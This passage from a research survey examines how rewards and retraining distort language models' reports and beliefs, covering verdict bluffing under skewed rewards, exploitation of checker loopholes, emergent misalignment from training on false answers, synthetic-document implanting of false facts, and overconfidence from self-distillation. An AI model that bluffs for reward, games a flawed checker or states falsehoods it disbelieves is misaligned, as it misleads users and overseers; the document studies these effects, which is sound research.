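If the probe's score measures how likely the model considers a goal to be derivable, that belief rose sharply for false cases, in most of them past the threshold for classifying them as true. The scores still distinguished true cases from false ones, but the result does not show that the reward left internal belief unchanged.

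The probe may also have measured a mixture of the truth and the planned answer instead of belief. Before training, the two-level model gave the right verdict on almost every problem, so the probe could have picked up both, as in the secret-value game. After the collapse, the planned verdict was always "derivable" while the truth still varied. A mixed probe would then raise the scores for false cases but keep the ranking intact, which matches the table.

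The evidence therefore shows that the models still distinguished true cases from false ones, but it doesn't show whether they came to treat false cases as more likely to be true. It covers only the logic task, since the study reports no probe results for code or abstention.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

An unchecked verdict is an extreme case of a checker that makes mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a general law for such checkers. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the checker accepts, FPR the share of wrong answers it accepts, and

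J = TPR − FPR

If an accepted answer pays 1, right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average. With w as the probability of a wrong answer, η as the learning rate and σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO changes w at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)²

J is the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear over training. If it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones would still train a model toward right answers, but one that accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones would train it toward wrong answers.

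Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupting the verdicts of the unit tests at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The results after 1,410 steps are averages of five runs:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
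| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Rad and colleagues also argue that as long as J is positive, noise in the checker affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Their runs were too short to show this, and by their analysis the claim holds only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the model settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so a noisier checker leaves more wrong answers however long training lasts.

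The same law gives the bluffing threshold when the rewards are changed, since a bluff on a buggy program always receives b and an attempt receives pr on average. The law also explains the lottery's effect on skill. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid lists equally often, so J between them was zero, and the success rate stayed at 77% wherever attempts remained common.

The law should be applied to each kind of case separately. In the code task at a ratio of 0.95, both models collapsed because wrong verdicts earned more than right ones on buggy programs. The reward still looked informative when averaged over equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, with right verdicts earning 0.29 and wrong verdicts 0.15.

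#### How much random error training tolerates

Random errors do little damage at moderate rates. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers. Reversing a share f of the groups gives J = 1 − 2f. Late in training, the average test score without noise was 89.0%. The score was within 1 percentage point of this when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and about 2 points below it at 30%.

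Larger error rates lowered the best score during training, from 90% without noise to 82% with 40% of groups reversed and 60% with half reversed. With half reversed, J was zero, but the score was still above the untrained model's 49%, probably because the penalty for answers without a proper code block was not corrupted. With only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, the results don't establish a safe limit. At 20% noise, the confidence interval includes a loss of almost 3 points.

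The pattern of errors mattered as well as their rate. The best score was 89% when Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of whole groups and 86% when they reversed 10% of individual answers, although this comparison rests on few runs. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of all its advantages, so a majority of intact groups can outweigh it. Reversing single answers changes which answers in a group look better than others.

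They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 70% and then fell to 65%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the true passes, so the smaller judge's problem was probably that it also accepted failures. They did only one run with each judge.

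Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same contrast in a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the same kind of loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

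The reward for an unchecked verdict is easy to earn, because a single word earns it on every buggy program or underivable goal. Measuring mistaken rewards before training would not reveal the danger. The two-level logic model bluffed on only about 1% of underivable goals at the start, but at a ratio of 0.80 it bluffed on nearly all of them within 60 steps.

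## Fine-tuning a model on its own false answers

The logic models that collapsed in *Honesty Is a Race* called nearly every goal derivable, although their activations still ranked the derivable goals above the others. If a developer trained the next model on those verdicts, its training data would include thousands of false statements that the first model could have recognized as false. The next model might come to believe these statements or only learn to say them.

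Most of the evidence on this step comes from researchers who deliberately taught a model falsehoods, using prompts or specially written documents rather than a reward that distorted its answers. The experiments therefore test how retraining on false reports affects belief, but not whether falsehoods produced by a reward would have the same effect.

### Five levels of wrong answers

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) collected falsehoods in a model's own words by prompting Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions incorrectly without hedging or hinting at the error. The questions covered grade-school math, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model then rewrote each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the answers into five levels.

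On a math problem whose answer is 108, a smaller model gave 110 at the first level and 240 at the fifth. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, it answered Madrid at the first level and the Gulf of Mexico at the fifth.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues deleted the prompt before training, so the data contained only questions and confident false answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each level and compared it with copies trained on correct answers. They then measured belief on new questions in three ways:

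| Measure | How it works | Result after training on false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers | The model answers in its own words | About as wrong as the training answers |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | The options are the true answer and one answer from each level | The truth still comes first |
| Truth probe | A probe scores true and false answers | It separates them less well, especially after training on very wrong answers |

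The model's stated belief clearly changed, but that doesn't show that it acquired false beliefs. The test questions were new, so the model had to produce false answers that training had not supplied. That looks more like a habit of answering wrongly than a set of learned false facts. The multiple-choice result supports this reading, but less strongly than it seems to, because a model could lose much of its confidence in the truth and still rank it first. With six options, the true answer can rank first with only 30% of the probability if each false answer gets 14%.

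The probe suggests that the model's internal belief moved, but probe scores can also change for other reasons. In the ally-and-rival game described earlier, Jayabahu also compared two probes on the same conversations between a Llama model and the rival. The probe fitted under the system prompt used in those conversations had an AUROC of 0.080, while the one fitted under a different prompt had 0.986. Both were perfect on conversations with the ally, and the model's weights were the same throughout.

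### Misbehavior on unrelated questions

Researchers had already found that fine-tuning on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave in many others, which they call emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that false answers with nothing harmful in them can have the same effect. The share of the model's replies to unrelated open-ended questions that were misaligned was 4% after training on the least wrong math answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

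In every subject, misalignment rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 on one set of test questions and stronger than 0.7 on another. General ability changed little, so damage to the model does not explain the misalignment.

The answers that the model believed least were also the most absurd, so these correlations can't separate the effect of disbelief from the effect of absurdity. Training on nonsense might cause misbehavior for reasons unrelated to disbelief. A better test would keep the false claim the same and vary how strongly the model comes to believe it.

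### One false fact taught in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran such a test with 12 facts that the model already knew, such as the British vote to leave the European Union. They again had the model write false answers, but used two different prompts:

- The instructed version told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, as if Remain had won by 52% to 48%, and never to admit that this was false.
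- The immersive version described a world in which the false outcome had happened, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The questions ranged from requests to explain the referendum to whether a phone plan's EU roaming covers a trip from London to Paris. As before, the prompts did not appear in the training data. Copies of the model trained on a third set of answers, which stated the true outcome, stayed at the original rate of misalignment.

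To measure what remained of the old belief, they used a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts)

Suppose the probe's scores average 2 for true statements about the referendum and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Surviving belief is then 2. If training raises the average for false statements to 2.3 and changes nothing else, surviving belief falls to −0.2, and the probe scores the false outcome as slightly more true than the real one.

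All models trained on false answers stated the false fact when asked new questions. After immersive training, surviving belief was below zero for most facts, so the model's internal belief had apparently changed to match its answers. Instructed training left more of the true belief in place and caused more misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. The difference was largest for long-established facts, such as which ocean is the largest, and close to zero for some news events.

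Within each version of the training, models that kept more of the true belief also misbehaved more. The correlation across facts was 0.96 for instructed training and 0.80 for immersive training, excluding a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that asserting something the model does not believe seems to cause the misalignment. Their evidence is suggestive, but belief cannot be the whole explanation, because immersive training caused less misbehavior even when models kept the same amount of the true belief.

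The difference between the two versions must come from the answers, since nothing else in the training data differed. It is hard to see what in the answers caused it. A harm filter flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset, compared with at least 76% of openly harmful advice. A simple classifier based on word counts told the two versions apart 89% of the time on facts it had seen, but only 60% on a new fact, where guessing would give 50%. Two sets of equally false answers can therefore affect a successor differently depending on how the earlier model came to write them, and a developer may not be able to tell the sets apart.

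### Facts implanted through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning goes further by training a model on many documents set in a world where a false claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed description of such a world, then had a language model turn it into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false facts this way, one at a time, and compared the results with those of a persuasive system prompt and a technique that edits single facts directly in the model's weights.

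One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests checked whether the model would use a claim like this as well as repeat it:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Consequences | Describe safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer from first principles after a warning that it was trained on something false |
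| Critique | Find the errors in a text that asserts the claim |
| Debate | Defend its answer for four turns against a second model |

The implanted claims held up well unless they contradicted basic knowledge. Models trained on the documents used the claims in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, and mostly kept to them when challenged. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In a separate test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at most 10% of the reasoning traces switched from one version of a fact to the other. Prompted models also used the claims in most tasks, but often gave them up under pressure. Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout.

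The more plausible a false claim was to the original model, the better the model learned it during fine-tuning. The probability that the model gave the false option before training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to critique a text.

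A standard truth probe rated most of the document-implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for claims that came only from a prompt, even though models readily abandoned those. A model may therefore abandon a claim when challenged even if a probe rates it as true.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and looked for linear probes that could tell the false ones from true statements on topics left out of the probe's training. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the probe may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than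 in ordinary text.

### Playing a role

A model can also assert false claims because it is playing someone who believed them. To test how firmly models hold such claims, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 personas from the past, including Darwin. They then had the model assert something the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and replied that many experts disagree.

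They compared this role-play training with two deeper interventions. The first, character training, teaches the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. The second trains the model on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment.

| Training | Rise in truth-probe score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
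|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable because the first two concern beliefs from the persona's era, while the last concerns other false statements. The last row's probe score also covers only the statements about historical evils. The comparison between role-play and character training is more direct, and it shows that a model can sound like Darwin with or without holding to Darwin's mistakes. After role-play training, the model did not give in to every objection: 65% of the time, it defended claims that were true and accepted in the persona's era.

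Probe scores were also weakly related to which individual statements role-playing models defended. The models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. This is still useful evidence that the probe measures something that affects how the model behaves.

These results seem to conflict with those of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who found the most misalignment where belief had moved least, but the two studies measured different beliefs. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in the fact that they had trained the model to deny, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief in claims that the medical-advice training never mentioned. A model could keep its belief about the referendum, learn to behave badly because it denies the result, and then become more accepting of falsehoods on other subjects.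 Nobody appears to have measured both kinds of belief in the same model.

### What turns a report into a belief

Warning a model that its training documents are false does little to stop it from believing them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the most absurd claims. When asked, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still changed the models' beliefs.

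An instruction to pretend worked much better. The training chats had a system prompt that listed the false facts, labeled them as false and told the model to act as if they were true. When Slocum and colleagues removed that prompt for testing, the model did not believe the claims. In their view, the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful answers. The same instruction gave only partial protection when it was placed at the top of a document instead of in a chat.

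The pretending prompt was present during training and absent from the test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed their prompt before training, so nothing in the data explained why the answers were false, and their models gave false answers without any prompt. A retraining loop resembles this second case. A saved answer includes no record that it earned a high reward for sounding certain, so nothing in the next model's training data links the certainty to a role.

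Leaving out the explanation is not enough to create a belief, because the instructed answers also lacked one and left much of the true belief in place. Plausibility and consistency also matter. Slocum and colleagues got better results when their documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none, so a successor might not discount a claim just because its source is weak.

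With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, training on more kinds of document barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to apply the claim in indirect ones. Training only on the assistant's side of a chat, which is the usual practice, implanted claims less well than training on whole conversations.

This evidence suggests that a successor is more likely to believe some reward artifacts than others. Thousands of unhedged statements that a composer died in 1791 would be plausible, consistent with one another and close to what the model already believed. Calling every logic goal derivable contradicts what the model can work out for itself, so a successor might learn to give that answer without believing it. The shop assistants' claims about unlisted product features would probably be closer to the first case. These predictions are based on experiments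 that didn't use a reward, and nobody has tested them.

Changes in belief would also be hard to test for. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often cannot tell whether a model is lying, playing a role or reporting a belief altered by its prompt. They recommend comparing the model's behavior across closely related situations. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. If it believed those answers, it should also rely on them in other tasks and with other listeners, not only when the name appears.

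### Experiments closer to the full chain

No published experiment appears to trace the whole chain from a reward that distorts a model's reports, through several rounds of retraining on those reports, to a measurement of the model's internal beliefs. Two studies from 2026 cover different parts of it.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) rewarded a model for presenting falsehoods as its own knowledge. They first trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly 1,000 facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. The model learned to act on new false facts placed in the tag, but often mentioned where it had found them. They then trained it with GRPO for 150 steps, giving a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never cited the tag or the prompt.

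The reward made the model cite its source less often. To see whether belief had changed, Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's middle layers as it answered. In the original model, false facts in the tag produced a strong signal. After the document training, the signal was about as low as it was for true facts, and it stayed low after the reward stage. Any change in belief therefore came mainly from the documents. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the reward may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag. They did not train another model on the rewarded answers.

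In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most 5" as "less than 5". When asked how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 7 are at most 5, it answered one instead of two. They then ran several rounds of self-play. In each round, the model wrote tasks and programs to solve them, and each program's output was the answer key for its task. The model then tried each task eight times from the description alone. If between one and seven of its answers matched the key, the next model trained on up to two of the matching solutions.

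They varied who wrote the program behind the key. The table gives the range over four series of runs after three rounds, on questions where the two readings lead to different answers:

| Source of the answer key | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 3–5% | 75–92% |
| The model's own program | 0–3% | 81–88% |
| A program by the model without the misreading | 23–58% | 26–61% |
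| No training on tasks of this kind | 2–4% | 61–91% |

When the model wrote its own answer key for a task, the program already contained the misreading, so running the code could not expose it. The loop then rewarded the false belief in every round. Where the misreading started at 75%, it rose to 83% and 88% with such tasks and fell to 61% and 71% without them. Where it started at about 92%, it fell to 81%, but other wrong answers replaced it, not the right one. A reward based on a model's own mistake can therefore preserve the mistake for several rounds, though it does not always strengthen it.

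Even a correct answer key does not help if the model never gives the right answer. Chauhan and colleagues also taught the model to count positions in a list from zero, so that "the second smallest" meant the third. It made this mistake nearly every time. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, so almost none of the corrective tasks reached the training data. In one series the model still made the mistake 96% of the time after six rounds, although in another the rate fell to 61%.

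The correct key also let false statements into the training data, because the filter checked only the final number. Of 840 selected solutions to the "at most" tasks, 29% began by stating the misreading but still reached the right count, and 11% included a number above the limit. After six rounds, the best series gave the right count 88% of the time when the limit itself was in the list. When it wasn't, the model counted too many numbers in 46% of its answers, up from 7%. For instance, it included 17 among the prices that were at most 16. The flawed solutions may have caused this new error, but so could the choice of training tasks, nearly all of which had the limit in the list.

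Chauhan and colleagues also tracked mistakes the model already made about Python. For example, it rounded 54.5 to 55, where Python gives 54. Before the loop, 61% of its answers to such questions contained this mistake. Three rounds with answer keys produced by running the code cut that to 4%. When the model's own unchecked predictions served as the key, the rate ended at 67% in one run and 42% in another. Those predictions mixed correct answers, the usual mistake and other errors, so they did not push the model consistently in one direction.

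All of these figures are shares of the model's answers, given in the same format as in training. They show how the model's stated belief changes over several rounds of training on data selected by a reward. Chauhan and colleagues did not use a probe or answer probabilities to check whether its internal belief also changed.

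## Self-distillation from a better-informed copy

A retraining loop can distort a model's confidence even if every solution it learns from is correct. This risk arises in on-policy self-distillation, a method that spread quickly in 2026 and uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Both copies get the question, but only the teacher gets extra information, such as the correct solution. The student writes the answers used in training, which is what "on-policy" means, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

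Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the example of finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. Training has three steps:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the problem and its solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14). It writes nothing, but at each point in the student's answer it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
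3. A training step brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at each of those points.

If both copies had the same prompt and settings, they would start with identical probabilities and the student would have nothing to learn.

The teacher's extra information can also be feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". Having read this, the teacher disagrees with the student mainly around the faulty piece of code. Each token gets its own advantage:

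A = log( p(token | question, feedback) / p(token | question) )

Suppose the student gives "maybe" a probability of 10% at some point in a proof, and the teacher, which has read the solution, gives it 1%. The advantage is ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ −2.3, so training makes "maybe" less likely there.

### Gains in science and programming

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to three advantages: it gives a training signal at every token, needs no larger teacher model, and trains the student on situations it actually gets into. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counted more than 200 works in the field by August 2026.

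In early results, SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO, and its answers were up to 11 times shorter. On programming problems it reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many generated answers. The version in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* matched GRPO on competition math using one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. The saving in computing time is smaller because each training step takes about twice as long.

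### Certainty without the solution

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about when 100 minor composers died. The model gets 60 right from memory. The teacher copy can read each date, so it is nearly always right and 99% confidence is justified. The student learns some of the dates, and also learns to state them flatly and add "99% confident". It can use that confident wording on any question, although the dates help only with those 100 composers. On composers outside the training set, it is still right about 60% of the time but now reports 99% confidence.

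*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) studies this kind of copying. The researchers varied how much information they gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model while it solved 100 math problems that it usually got wrong. They then counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps".

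| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The answers contained fewer words expressing doubt mostly because they were shorter, but the rate of such words also fell, from 14 per 1,000 tokens to fewer than 5.

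To test what a model learns from answers written with access to the solution, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers of this kind and another on 800 correct answers written without help.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided answers | Trained on solution-guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
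| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Training on correct answers therefore did great harm when the model had written them using information it would not have later. The guided answers were also about one-sixth as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing doubt from the effect of removing reasoning steps.

SDPO had a similar effect. When the teacher saw full solutions, the DeepSeek model's score fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO slightly improved both. Hiding the solution's reasoning from the teacher reduced the damage. One AIME problem was to count the ways to fill a grid with digits under two conditions. The SDPO-trained model found that each column's digits add up to 9, but it ignored a further condition on the top row and answered 1,000. The GRPO-trained model kept checking its work and reached the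 right answer, 45.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Kim and colleagues compared the training data to explain why a method that helped in chemistry hurt in math. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types. The programming set had 131 problems, and they tested the model on the same problems with additional test cases. The math set had about 14,000 varied problems, and they tested the model on different ones.

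They then trained Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 math problems. With up to 128, SDPO quickly scored well on the training problems and shortened the answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On unfamiliar problems, SDPO hurt performance most when it had the fewest training problems, and even with the full set it left the model below its starting point. GRPO improved steadily as the number of problems grew, and its answers expressed more doubt. A developer who tested SDPO only on familiar problems would therefore see its best results with the small training sets that hurt generalization most.

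#### Whether the missing doubt causes the harm

Kim and colleagues also penalized the ten words directly during GRPO training. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is evidence that suppressing doubt can cause some of the harm, although the penalty again changed answer length.

A later experiment by Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), reported in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, makes the explanation less certain. They kept the teacher and solutions the same but changed how the student wrote its training answers. Training on short, direct answers improved the student's results on later reasoning tests, while training on long reasoning worsened them. The teacher discouraged words of doubt in both cases, so this alone can't explain the difference. When they weakened the training signal on those words, the student used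 them about as often as before.

The solution given to the teacher also helped less than expected. On 384 math problems, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when the teacher was given no solution, 1.7 when it was given a wrong answer and 3.1 when it was given a polished solution. The teacher used the model's long-reasoning mode while the student answered directly, so the student could learn from the teacher even when the teacher had no extra information. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that correct and incorrect solutions from a larger model pushed the student in nearly the same direction, except on the tokens of the final answer. Much of what the student copies is evidently a way of reasoning rather than the facts in the solution.

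The method's benefits also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found improvements only in narrow conditions. In other conditions, answers grew longer without benefit, performance declined, or the model collapsed.

### When the teacher changes too

In most of these experiments, the teacher's weights stay fixed. If the teacher is also updated from the student, the method becomes a retraining loop. Kim and colleagues tested this by moving the teacher's weights 5% of the way toward the student's at each update. Answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. The researchers suggest that a more confident student produces a more confident teacher, which then makes the student even more confident.

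The loop has a fixed point where teacher and student give the same probabilities, so seeing the solution makes no difference. A model could reach this point by learning to solve every problem or by ignoring the solution. Robert and Qader describe work in which refreshing the teacher on a fixed schedule tied it to a student that was already getting worse. Refreshing the teacher only after the student's reward had improved fixed this. Some of these collapses appeared only after several hundred steps, so a short trial could miss them.

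### Separating skill from confidence

Words such as "maybe" are a poor measure of calibration. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (April 2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues asked models to end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. They tested SDPO and a related method, SDFT, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). In SDFT, the teacher sees a demonstration of a good answer. The demonstrations ended with a confidence near 1, and the student trained on those confidence tokens as well as the reasoning.

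Their theoretical argument has three parts. Let X be the question, Z the teacher's extra information, and A the answer. Let R be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- **Missing information:** If Z says something about R that X does not, no rule based on X alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of being right. The best estimate from X, by squared error, is P(R = 1 | X), the student's own success rate.
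- **Lower entropy:** H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X), where H is average entropy and I is how much Z reveals about the answer beyond what X does. The teacher's answers are therefore less spread out than the student's evidence warrants.
- **Selection:** Developers choose information that helps. The teacher is then right more often than the student, so a student that copies the teacher's confidence is overconfident.

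Only the selection argument leads directly to overconfidence, and it assumes most of its conclusion. The missing-information argument even implies that a student that learned the teacher's average confidence would stay calibrated, provided nobody had selected the information. Whether the student learns this average depends on the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes.

In a simple example, a student cannot tell 100 two-answer questions apart, and its preferred answer is right on 60 of them. The teacher gives that answer 99% on those 60 questions and 1% on the other 40. Minimizing KL(teacher‖student), as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* does, leads the student to the ordinary average of these probabilities, about 60%. Minimizing KL(student‖teacher), the version that Zhang and colleagues analyze, leads it to a rescaled geometric average, which is 71%. With teacher probabilities of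 99.99% and 0.01%, this second version leads the student to 86%, although its accuracy is 60% in every case.

#### The CaOPD method

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), changes only the number at the end:

1. The student answers the question several times, usually eight.
2. A checking program finds the share of right answers.
3. That share replaces the stated confidence in both the student's training answer and the teacher's prompt.
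4. Distillation proceeds as usual.

If five of eight answers to a question are right, the student learns the teacher's reasoning but learns to state a confidence of 0.625. SDPO already generates several answers per question, so the method only adds the work of checking them. With four or fewer answers per question, the models remained overconfident. A single answer, for instance, can only give a confidence target of 0 or 1.

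These are the results for Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions:

| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | +12.9 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 |

Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary distillation made overconfidence worse, but in their figures for the subjects the models trained on, overconfidence fell. Average confidence rose in all eight combinations of two models, two subjects and two methods, but accuracy rose by more each time, so the gap between them shrank.

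The claim holds better when the model is tested on a subject outside its training data. After SDFT on tool use, the Olmo 3 model's calibration error (ECE) on chemistry rose from 0.492 before any training to 0.574, and its accuracy fell slightly. In all four such transfers, ECE was higher than the original model's, by 0.005 to 0.082. This matches the composer example, where the confident manner carries over to new questions more readily than the knowledge does.

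Ordinary distillation also made confidence less informative. On tool use, Qwen3-8B gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs after SDFT, down from 39.6%. Its average confidence was 99.6%, so most pairs were ties. CaOPD raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 55.5% and brought the gap between average confidence and accuracy to −0.7 points. But the gap was small because overconfidence on some answers offset underconfidence on others, and ECE was still 0.228.

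CaOPD preserved accuracy in most comparisons, but its calibration transferred unevenly across tasks. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B still reported 95% confidence on tool use, where it was right 65% of the time. When no checking program is available, the method can count how often the student agrees with an answer from the informed teacher. On chemistry, this gave an ECE of 0.271, compared with 0.266 with the checker. "Rewarding calibrated confidence" covers methods that restore calibration through the reward instead.

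### Whether internal belief changed

A model can stop writing "maybe" without changing the numerical confidence it states, and either can change while the model still treats a claim as equally likely to be true. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and words of doubt, but not calibration. Zhang and colleagues measured stated confidence. They argue that distillation sharpens the model's internal probabilities, but they did not measure those directly. Their evidence that CaOPD leaves the reasoning intact is that accuracy did not fall.

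Kim and colleagues measured one internal quantity, average next-token entropy. After SDPO it fell from 0.378 to 0.248 in the DeepSeek model but stayed at about 0.10 in Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off. They interpret the drop as a real loss of internal uncertainty. The loss of words expressing doubt cannot fully explain it. Before training, those words had an average entropy of 1.34 but made up only 1.4% of the tokens, so removing them would lower the overall average by about 0.01.

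Next-token entropy reflects uncertainty about wording and about which step to try next, as well as uncertainty about the answer. It can also be a poor guide to how varied a model's reasoning is. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which a self-distilled model had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO but produced a narrower range of solutions. A fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence that the model now treats its answers as more likely to be true.

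Stated confidence is no better as a substitute for measuring internal belief. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated on trivia questions with a probe's estimate from its activations. The questions were sorted into four groups by how far the stated figure exceeded the probe's. In one group, the average difference was 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training the model on its own stated scores left it almost unchanged, at 0.588. Testing internal belief before and after training would require questions whose solutions the teacher never saw.

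## Rewarding calibrated confidence

CaOPD trains a student model to state its own success rate as its confidence. A developer can instead reward a model based on how its stated confidence compares with actual results, so that the model earns the most when that confidence is accurate.

### Proper scoring rules

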